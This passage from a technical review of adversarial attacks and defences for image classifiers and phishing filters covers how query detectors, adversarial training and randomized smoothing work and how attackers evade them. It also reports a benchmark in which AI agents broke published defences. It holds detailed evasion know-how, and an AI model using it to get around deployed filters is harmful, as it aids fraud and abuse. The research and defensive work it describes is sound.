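The original evaluation of QPA tested Square Attack only with an ℓ2 budget. Ali and colleagues found that the attack succeeded 1% of the time with an ℓ2 budget, but 32.5% of the time with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. QPA detected 98% of the queries in the ℓ∞ test, but the few it let through before the first alarm were often enough for the attack to succeed.

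AdvQDet was the hardest to evade. Ali and colleagues designed a new attack for it that makes the queries look less alike to the encoder while keeping the attacked part of the image visible. They attacked each of 200 ImageNet photographs up to 22 times, starting each run from a new random point and stopping once an attack succeeded. They raised the budget twice during the test. They then repeated the test with random cropping, in which the operator crops each incoming image to a random part and enlarges that part. The success rates in the table are cumulative, so each row includes the successes from the rows above.

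| Runs so far | Largest budget so far | Modified Square Attack | New attack | New attack against random cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 14.0% | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 24.5% | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 0.07 | 31.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 22 | 0.09 | 49.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |

The final 75.5% is therefore the share of photographs on which at least one of 22 runs succeeded, not the success rate of a single attack with a budget of 0.09. The first ten runs used a budget of 0.05. Random cropping lowered the share to 49.0%. Ali and colleagues give the improvement as "up to 26.5%", but that figure is in percentage points. In relative terms, cropping prevented about 35% of the successes.

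The Square Attack column helps explain the others. AdvQDet detected 99.71% of the queries, which leaves about two undetected in a run of 700. The attack still succeeded on almost half of the photographs, and with so few undetected queries, the model's answers can't have guided it much. Each run was close to a blind guess with a large change to the image, and a weak classifier will misclassify some of these images. A detector that looks for repetition can't prevent this, because an image that fools the model on the first attempt resembles no stored query.

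Random cropping reduced the new attack's success rate to about what Square Attack achieved without cropping, because it removes some of the material that made the queries look different. But an attacker can adapt to cropping. When Ali and colleagues adjusted their attack and allowed it 5,000 queries instead of 700, its success rate in a single run with a budget of 0.05 rose from 11% to 17%.

### Detection against false alarms

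Making a detector stricter catches more attacks but also flags more honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) describe this as a fundamental trade-off in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. A detector flags queries whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Honest users sometimes send very similar images, and attackers can make theirs less similar, so any threshold will misclassify some queries.

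Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter, which raised the share of legitimate images it flagged from 0.2% to 0.9%. Their attacks automatically adjusted by spacing their queries further apart, and each still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

Even small false-alarm rates matter because nearly all traffic is honest. On a service that receives a million images a day from honest users, these two rates would produce 2,000 and 9,000 false alarms. If an attacker sent 1,600 queries on the same day and the detector flagged every one, most of the alarms an operator investigated would still involve honest users. The attack would account for less than half of the alarms at the lower rate and about 15% at the higher rate.

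The problem is worse when all of a service's images look alike. Ali and colleagues measured how often AdvQDet confused images from different classes. On German traffic signs, flagging images at a similarity of 0.90 raised false alarms for 16% of stop signs and 99.5% of signs for a speed limit of 80. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced these figures to 0.5% and 73%, but it lets an attacker send more similar queries without being flagged.

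A false alarm from AdvQDet can do more harm than a refusal because the user gets the answer for someone else's image. In one collection of skin photographs, 97% of those showing basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, set off false alarms when compared with non-cancerous ones at the 0.90 setting. A patient with cancer could receive the answer for another person's harmless spot. Ali and colleagues suggest that retraining part of the detector on such images might help.

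### Resets, shared records and privacy

No operator can keep every query forever. Blacklight cites Facebook's moderation systems, which handled about 300 million images a day. At 2 GB per million images, storing their fingerprints would take another 600 GB daily. Blacklight assumes that the operator erases the record every day or two, and QPA also resets every 24 hours.

An attacker can exploit this by stopping at each refusal and continuing after the next reset. The Blacklight and QPA papers both conclude that this would take far too long. With daily resets, they estimate 1,092 days for the fastest attack in the Blacklight tests and 333 days for QPA. Both figures assume that the attacker continues a single long search. The runs that Ali and colleagues tested are independent, so at one run per day, all 22 would take about three weeks.

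The defender could keep records longer, but would then have to store and search more of them. QPA reduces this burden by keeping only the most suspicious groups in memory and moving the rest to disk, though the daily reset erases the records in both places.

A record of queries shared by all users solves the problem of multiple accounts, but it can cause false alarms because different people often upload the same picture. When Li, Shan and colleagues downloaded 80,000 photographs for each of 20 search terms from the photo-sharing site Flickr, about 1,000 in each set were exact copies of others, which they removed before counting false alarms. An operator could safely give an exact copy the same answer as before, since this tells an attacker nothing new. Slightly resized or recompressed copies are harder to handle because they look much like the successive queries in an attack.

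Storing queries also puts users' privacy at risk, as Chen, Carlini and Wagner pointed out. Their detector stores the encoder's 256 numbers instead of the image, and Blacklight stores only hashes, which are hard to turn back into a picture. But even hashes can reveal information about other users if the detector checks everyone's queries against the same record. A user whose photograph is refused the first time they submit it can infer that someone else has probably submitted a nearly identical one since the last reset.

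## Adversarial training and randomized smoothing

Hidden scores, weak noise and query monitoring leave the decision boundary roughly where it was, so an attacker who needs few or no queries can still cross it. Adversarial training and randomized smoothing move the boundary. Adversarial training teaches the model with attacked images, so that small changes are less likely to alter its answer. Randomized smoothing has the model label many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent label, which lets the operator prove that no change below a certain length will alter the result.

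### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed minimizing the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

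Here x is a training image, y is its label, L is the loss, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that move no pixel by more than ε. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training.

In the linear example with 10,000 pixels, a budget of 0.02 lets the attacker lower the score by 2. Adversarial training therefore treats an image with a score of 2 as if it lay on the boundary. To reduce the loss, it has to raise the scores of such images or shrink weights that do little to separate the classes.

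No such formula gives the worst change for a neural network, so the training has to search for it. Each round works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and change every pixel by a random amount within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has left the budget, move it back to the edge.
3. Repeat step 2 several times. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
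4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, with their correct labels.

Steps 1 to 3 are an attack called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, although new weights would also change which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem implies that the update still moves the weights in a direction that reduces the worst-case loss, if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly here, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

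Adversarial training depends on how close PGD gets to the worst case. To test this, the group ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses for each image were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The similar losses are good evidence for this but not proof, and the group acknowledged that rare, much more damaging changes to an image could exist.

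Adversarial training with a weaker inner attack can fail completely. When the group trained networks on single large steps of the fast gradient sign method, the networks learned to handle those images but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every image the same label. A robust boundary has to keep clear of a whole box of altered versions around each training image, not just separate the images themselves, so it has to be more complicated and needs a larger network.

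The group's large CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 45.8% of images altered by 20 steps of PGD. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the attacker lacked its weights and used examples made on a separately trained copy. On unaltered images its accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training.

### Clean and robust accuracy

The main public comparison of such models is RobustBench, a leaderboard created by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. It lists each model's clean accuracy (on unaltered images) and robust accuracy (the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack). The standard test is AutoAttack, a set of four white-box and black-box attacks. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

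| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | Best listed | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | Best listed | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | Best listed | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | Ordinary training | 76.52% | 0% |
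| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | Best listed | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The improvement over ordinary training is very large, but an attacker who can choose the image needs only one success. The best CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 26.29% of images, either from the start or under attack. If the attacker picks five images at random, there is a 78% chance that the model misclassifies at least one of them in this way.

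The leaderboard budgets are also small. The attacks that made chatbots describe the wrong picture mostly used 16/255, twice the CIFAR-10 budget and four times the ImageNet one, so the leaderboard figures don't show how well a model would resist changes of that size.

### The cost in accuracy and computing

In the ImageNet rows, the best robust model is more accurate on clean images than the ordinary one, but it is a Swin-L, a much larger and newer design than the ordinary ResNet-50. The rows therefore don't show that robustness comes without a loss of accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust models from the leaderboard with ordinary models of the same design, or of a related design where no exact match was available.

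| Dataset and budget | Average loss of clean accuracy | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 0.5 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |

These averages include many older models, so the best current methods probably lose less clean accuracy. The loss is still substantial for an operator who could have used any ordinary model. The ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.9% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 91.0%. On a service where attacks are rare, the extra mistakes on honest users' images could easily outnumber the attacks the defence prevents.

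Training also takes much more computation, because every attack step requires another pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for each update with a ten-step attack at nine times that of ordinary training. They trained the best CIFAR-10 model in the table, using 300 million images from image generators and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Once trained, the model runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size.

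More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of smaller models and predicted that robust accuracy would rise slowly and level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) had also reported that extra computing power helps adversarial training less than ordinary training.

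Perfect robust accuracy may not be the right goal. In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people classified only about 90% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly. The rest no longer looked like their original class, because a change of 8/255 can alter what such a small image seems to show. A model that gives one of these images a new label may be right, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

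Progress on the leaderboard has slowed. All the CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ budget that Bunzel took from it in July 2026 dated from 2018 to 2024. Newer defences still tend to build on adversarial training. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a component to adversarially trained networks and reports higher robust accuracy with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

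### Robustness to one kind of change

Adversarial training prepares the network only for changes in the set S. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single colour value by 0.5, about 16 times as much as the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 is within the ℓ∞ budget, but the ℓ2 length of that change is 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Training against either budget therefore leaves out some changes that the other allows.

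Resistance to one kind of perturbation may partly carry over to others. Mądry and colleagues reported that their digit classifier, trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, also withstood fairly large ℓ2 changes. But its accuracy dropped sharply when the ℓ∞ budget rose just above 0.3.

Natural changes can also fall outside the set used in adversarial training. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model classified 74.4% correctly, while three models trained against ℓ∞ attacks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, but it does so smoothly, and people can often still recognise the object. Averaged over all the kinds of damage in the test collection, including noise and blur, adversarial training does help, though. An operator therefore has to test a robust model on the changes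 likely to appear in users' pictures.

### A vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing starts with any classifier f and builds a new one from it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define the new classifier's label for an image x as the label that f gives most often to

x + noise

where the noise changes every colour value by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. The amounts follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

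Suppose f labels 99% of the noisy copies "panda". An attacker who adds a change δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If the shift is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so only a limited share of the votes can change. Cohen and colleagues worked out the largest possible loss. The worst case for the defender is a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift, and the winner's share then falls from p to

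Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the change. Φ(z) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard normal distribution is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation. "Panda" keeps its majority as long as the result is above one half, which holds for every change shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

R is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16. A change of length 1 would leave "panda" with at least Φ(2.33 − 2), or about 63%, of the votes. At length 1.16, its guaranteed share falls to 50%, so it is no longer guaranteed a majority.

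The proof assumes nothing about f, so it applies to a network of any size or design. No formula that uses only the share of votes can guarantee the label against longer changes, because for any such change, some classifier has the same share at x but gives a different majority label after the change. A particular network may well resist longer changes, but proving that requires more information about the network.

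### Model runs and certified accuracy

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the operator must estimate it by running f on a sample of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100 runs to identify the likely winner and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its share, which they used as p in the formula. They limited the chance of issuing a wrong certificate to at most 0.1%.

So many runs are necessary because a small sample can't show that p is very close to 1. If all 100 copies in a sample received the same label, the lower bound on p at this confidence would be only 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 when σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all agreed, the bound would be 0.99993 and the radius 1.91. A thousand times as many runs would therefore make the radius only about two and a half times as large.

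On one graphics card of the time, a certificate took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph. An operator who wants only the majority label, without a radius, can use far fewer runs. The group's system labelled an ImageNet photograph in 0.15 seconds using 100 runs, though an ordinary classifier needs only one.

The table gives the group's 2019 results on ImageNet, which later methods have improved on. Certified accuracy is the share of images that receive the correct label and a certificate of at least the stated radius.

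| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise increases the largest possible radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. An ordinary ResNet-50, the type of network the group smoothed, has a clean accuracy of about 76%.

### What the certificate leaves out

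A certificate covers only changes whose ℓ2 length is below R. Within a length of 1, an attacker can alter ten pixels by 80 of the 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by eight steps. But a change of length 1.16 spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph moves each value by only about three quarters of a step. Covering every change within the ImageNet leaderboard's ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 would require a radius of about 6.1. The certificate also doesn't cover fog, rotation or cropping, which usually produce much longer changes.

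A randomized smoothing certificate guarantees that the label will stay the same for any perturbation smaller than the certified radius, but the label may still be wrong. If the model confidently mistakes a wolf for a dog, the label "dog" can have a large certified radius.

An attacker may also be able to stop the system from answering. The procedure abstains when the votes for the two leading labels are too close for the sample to show clearly which would win. Cohen and colleagues point out that a change slightly shorter than R could bring the vote close enough to a tie to make the procedure abstain often. On ordinary ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.25, the system abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An operator who sends unanswered cases to human reviewers might have many more to send during an attack.

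### Noise that the attacker can know about

An attacker can defeat weak noise meant to confuse them by averaging over repeated queries. With randomized smoothing, the operator already does the averaging, so repeating queries or running the model privately only lets the attacker estimate the smoothed classifier more accurately. The theorem shows that this classifier's boundary lies at least R away from a certified image. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the weights, the value of σ and the whole procedure, and has unlimited computing time.

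The attacker must not be able to predict the individual noise patterns, because the 0.1% error rate depends on the operator drawing the noise independently of the image. If the operator reused the same 100 patterns for every image and the attacker knew them, the attacker could search for a change that fools the model on most of those 100 noisy copies, and the sample would then misrepresent the true vote. The noise needs to be unpredictable here only to keep the estimate accurate.

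The noise also has to be much stronger than the input noise used as a defence against queries, which had a strength of only about 0.02 to 0.07 in the experiments. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224-by-224 photograph has a total length of about 194, more than 160 times the certified radius of 1.16. An ordinary network would make many mistakes on such pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images.

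### Testing a defence by attacking it

A certificate gives a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound. One small CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 32.64%, so the two bounds nearly meet. This guarantee required a large sacrifice in clean accuracy, which is only 44.73%. Adversarially trained models usually have only the upper bound, so a stronger attack could lower their scores.

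To limit this uncertainty, Croce and colleagues generally admit to RobustBench only models that have usable gradients, answer without randomness and don't run an optimization for each input. Defences that break these rules often only hide the gradients from the attacker, although the group makes an exception for defences with provable guarantees, such as randomized smoothing. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks and ranks each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it under attack.

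Such attacks have lowered several models' robust accuracy scores. Adding the MeanSparse component to the best CIFAR-10 model seemed to raise its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the component reduced the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's. Bunzel's 2026 comparison still lists MeanSparse as the most robust model, based on the 75.28% figure. Another model fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers included adversarial examples made on the network it was derived from. A third fell from 18.50% to 7.40% in a test with 30 restarts of Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

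The standard test is therefore useful for comparing similar models, but it is weaker evidence that a new kind of defence works. An adaptive attack takes expert time, and there are already thousands of papers on adversarial robustness.

### AI agents that break defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work. An agent receives the code of an image-classification defence, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It can write and run programs, and must return altered images within the budget. The attack succeeds if the defended model's accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy.

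The first part of the benchmark contains 24 defences from a Google self-study course, rewritten to be short and easy to analyse. The second contains 51 implementations from published research, in their original and often untidy code.

| Attacker | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

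The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real defences. Success on tidy exercises was therefore a poor guide to success on research code.

An earlier version of the paper reports where the attacks failed. Carlini and colleagues had each agent work through four steps: run the defended model, make it possible to compute gradients through it, take a single gradient step, and extend this to a full attack. Of the 51 real defences, Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed the first step for 31, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Many failures were ordinary software problems. For example, none of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow. In other cases, the agent could compute gradients, but they pointed in useless directions and it never found a way around this.

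A defence that survives such a test may not be robust, because the agent may have failed to get its attack code working. Successful attacks are more informative, although attacks on some of the defences had already been published and the models might have seen them in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, since giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

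The tests cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so it makes sense to run an automated attack on any new defence before deploying it, and to call in an expert if the attack fails. An operator can give the agent working, up-to-date code, which removes some of the obstacles that stopped the agents in the benchmark.

The 2025 scores probably understate what agents can do now. The benchmark's public logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, cover only GPT-4o, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, and no one seems to have published scores for 2026 models. Results from a related area suggest rapid progress. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents repeatedly modified and tested programs for white-box attacks on language models, and the attacks they found outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

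## Email and phishing filters in production

Anyone who knows an address can send an email to it, so an attacker can test an email filter without opening an account. In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security tested Email Protection, the spam filter of the security company Proofpoint, this way. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed et al., 2024), a critique of research on adversarial examples, describes the case. The filter wrote its model's scores into each email's header, technical information that mail programs normally hide. The researchers sent many emails and used the scores to train a substitute model, on which they could work out how to get past the real filter.

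### A score in the email header

The flaw's entry in the US vulnerability database, NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, covers versions of the filter up to 8 September 2019. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the matching entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10.

Proofpoint argued in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that the leak mattered little, because the exposed number was an intermediate score from an older engine and the product didn't use it directly to block spam. Most customers also ran a newer engine, which updates its model in real time and scores messages differently for each recipient. The company added that it updated its spam rules every five minutes.

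The response advised customers to change their settings and announced no software patch. The main advice was to have the filter reject messages to addresses that don't exist, because the customer's own mail server could otherwise return such a message to the sender with the scores still in the header. Customers could also remove the scores from all headers, which Proofpoint said did not make the filter less effective.

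The company's arguments are plausible, though it had an interest in playing down the flaw. A copy goes out of date when the original changes, and scores for one recipient may be a poor guide to another's. But a copy could still be useful, since the 2016 substitutes worked without being accurate. The leak also revealed more in email than it would have on an image service, because a spammer normally can't see whether a message reached the inbox. The header provided this feedback, which even a label-only attack needs. Vassilev and colleagues list the case as a demonstration by researchers that did not lead to attacks in the wild.

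### How phishers evade a commercial detector

Criminals do evade such filters, but apparently by simpler means. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples made with gradients. They also obtained data from a cybersecurity company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. When the detector is uncertain about a page, human analysts decide.

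In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages according to the group's slides, or 4,600 according to Vassilev and colleagues. The great majority were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the group identified 100 pages that phishers had altered in ways that evade detection, and found no sign of optimization in any of them. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the page, misspelled words or added patterns to the background.

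This sample can't be used to estimate how often phishers use optimization, because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. If an attacker pushed a page far past the decision boundary, the detector would label it legitimate with high confidence, and no analyst would look at it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove such attacks didn't happen. Still, simple tricks were enough to make a commercial detector uncertain, so phishers have little reason to try anything harder.

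In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past detectors they could query but not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than an attack algorithm. A criminal might well prefer the faster method, although researchers would rank it as less efficient.

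One practitioner quoted on the group's poster argues that the optimization in an attack takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common. That may be less true now than in 2022, because AI agents have since broken some published defences for a few dollars each.

A phishing page also has to fool a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed screenshots of real and fake pages to 470 people, who knew the study was about phishing. Participants recognised the evasive pages from the 2022 sample more often than ordinary phishing pages, so evading the detector had made those pages less convincing. But of four alterations the researchers made themselves, only added typos were clearly easier to notice. Replacing the whole background, a far larger change to the image, mostly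 went unnoticed. A perturbation budget based on the number of changed pixels would wrongly treat the background change as more noticeable than the typos.

Fraudsters have used equally direct methods against face recognition. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. Eykholt and colleagues describe two fraudsters in China who fed animated photographs into a tax system's face check in 2018, using a modified phone that bypassed the camera. Most of these inputs are not adversarial examples in the narrow sense, because nobody limited the size of the change.

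More recent papers still rely on the 2022 evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best one, because real attackers may not compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence that anyone has used gradients to hide a network intrusion, and argues that resource-intensive defences against such attacks bring little benefit there. Neither claim is based on new observations of attackers, so the field evidence is thin and several years old.

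### When a blocked attempt costs more than one that passes

Researchers usually measure an attack by its total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong measure for a filter. Someone who uploads a harmless picture to a social network pays almost nothing, but an upload that the filter blocks can get the account suspended. They call a query "flagged" if the model puts it in the forbidden class, and write the cost of an attack as

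cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of all queries, Q_flagged the number of flagged ones, c₀ the basic cost of any query and c_flagged the extra cost of a flagged one.

The standard attacks do poorly by this measure. On an ImageNet network, HopSkipJump needed a median of 3,591 queries to get within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, and half of those queries were flagged. RayS, which changes every pixel by the same amount and searches for the best pattern of increases and decreases, needed only 328, but 74% of those were flagged.

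The improvement comes from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with only one egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time. An attacker can look for the decision boundary between a harmless image and a forbidden one in the same way, moving from the harmless image towards the forbidden one in small steps so that only the last query is flagged. HopSkipJump instead uses binary search along the line between the two images, which takes far fewer queries, but about half of them are flagged.

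Suppose the line has 10,000 steps and an ordinary query costs a tenth of a cent. The table shows the cost of finding the boundary once, using the worst case for the two step-by-step searches.

| Search | Queries | Flagged | Cost if a flag costs $1 | Cost if a flag costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 14 | About 7 | $7.01 | $700.01 |
| Steps of 100, then steps of 1 | 200 | 2 | $2.20 | $200.20 |
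| Steps of 1 | 10,000 | 1 | $11.00 | $110.00 |

The best search therefore depends on the price of a flag, which the operator largely sets.

Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt several attacks on this principle and reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. Their version of RayS reached a perturbation of 8/255 with 103 to 181 flagged queries on three tasks, less than half as many as the original, but it made two to three times as many unflagged queries. HopSkipJump's probes are harder to improve because the attacker doesn't know which side of the boundary a random probe will land on. The stealthiest ℓ2 attack cut flagged queries by a factor of at most 1.8 and needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. It makes sense only if a flagged query is about a thousand times as harmful to the attacker as an unflagged one.

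They also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 ImageNet photographs that another classifier had labelled "not safe for work" with high confidence. The new version of RayS needed 79 flagged queries, compared with 172 for the original, to reach a median change of 32/255, which is noticeable. The commercial detector was harder to evade than the research models, probably because it accepted only ordinary image files, which round away very fine adjustments.

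*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises the stealthy attacks for ignoring how many unflagged queries they make, since some make millions of them for every hundred flagged ones, and develops attacks that take both counts into account. Eykholt and colleagues object that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert an operator. That is true if the queries come from a single account, but an attacker can spread them over many.

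### Measures around the model

A deployed model is usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has four layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that send many queries. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The final decision draws on several layers and isn't immediate, so a spammer may not know what caused it.

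Hiding the scores is the easiest measure and would have stopped the Proofpoint attack in its original form. It hinders attackers who use scores to guide their changes or to train a substitute model, but not those who need only labels. It also takes information away from legitimate customers, some of whom used Proofpoint's headers to see the scores in their other software. An operator can often avoid this by showing scores to the customer and removing them from anything that goes back to the sender.

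For some models, the operator can withhold the label as well. Hospitals use models to spot suspicious access to patient records, and companies use them to find malware on their networks. Eykholt and colleagues point out that neither kind of model needs a public query service. An attacker would have to infer the label from indirect signs, such as malware that has stopped contacting the attacker's server.

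A quota limits the number of queries per account, so it mainly hinders attackers who need thousands. A quota on flagged queries is more precise. If a service closed an account after five flagged uploads, the original RayS would use up 35 accounts for a typical image on the commercial detector, and the stealthy version 16. The protection then depends on the price of an account. Requiring a phone number or a payment raises that price, but it also shuts out honest people who can't or won't provide one. A strict limit can also lock out heavy users. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures, someone who uploads 1,000 holiday photographs will have about ten flagged and lose the account.

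Delaying each answer slows attacks in which each query depends on the previous result. At one answer an hour, RayS's 328 queries would take about two weeks. The delay would slow HopSkipJump less, because the attacker can send all the probes of one round together. Honest users wait just as long, which may be acceptable for a review of reported spam but not for a login. A delay does not stop an attacker who prepares an image on a substitute model and sends it once.

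That attacker is the hardest to stop from outside the model, and independent signals are among the few measures that help. Altering the pixels of a phishing page doesn't change the age of its web address or the history of the account that sent the link. If the image model misses 20% of attacks and a second check also misses 20%, only 4% get past both, provided the misses are unrelated. The second check also adds false alarms. If each check blocks 1% of legitimate messages, together they block nearly 2%.

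Human review works best against label-only attackers, who have to search near the decision boundary, where the model is least certain. Reviewers won't see an image that is already far past the boundary. At two minutes a page, reviewing the 9,000 uncertain pages of July 2022 would have taken 300 hours, and honest senders wait while their messages are in the queue. An attacker could deliberately lengthen that queue by sending borderline material.

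Retraining makes attacks tuned to the old decision boundary less reliable and makes attackers' copies of the filter outdated. It helps less against adversarial examples transferred from other models, since separately trained models share many weaknesses. Each new version may also make new mistakes on legitimate messages. If the operator retrains on whatever the system has recently received, an attacker can influence training. Vassilev and colleagues describe this risk for detectors that protect industrial plants, where an attacker who imitates faulty sensors during retraining can cause the detector to miss a later attack.

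Query detection and adversarial training can strengthen each other. When Eykholt and colleagues ran Square Attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images without a query detector, the attack eventually succeeded on every image. With the detector Blacklight running, the attack fooled an ordinary network on 24 images before Blacklight detected it, and an adversarially trained network on 13. The attack needed more queries to fool the adversarially trained network, which gave Blacklight more chances to detect it.

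### Response time as a leak

A system with several layers can reveal a model's confidence through its response time, even if it returns only labels. Suppose a fast model answers in 20 milliseconds, and the service calls a slower one, which takes another 200, only when the fast model is less than 90% confident. An attacker who times the responses can tell whether the fast model's confidence is above or below 90%.

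This gives the attacker a second boundary, which lies closer to the original image than the one where the label changes. In principle, HopSkipJump would work on it too. Variable network delays make the timing noisier, but the attacker can repeat a query and average the times. Delays can also reveal human review, because a post that normally appears at once but takes an hour has probably gone to a reviewer. Replies that come too quickly may reveal a detector that answers suspicious queries from its records.

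The operator can stop the leak by delaying every answer until the slowest path would have finished. If nine images in ten need only the fast model, this raises the average wait from 40 to 220 milliseconds. Random delays add less waiting time, but an attacker can average them out over repeated queries.

### Defences that change during an attack

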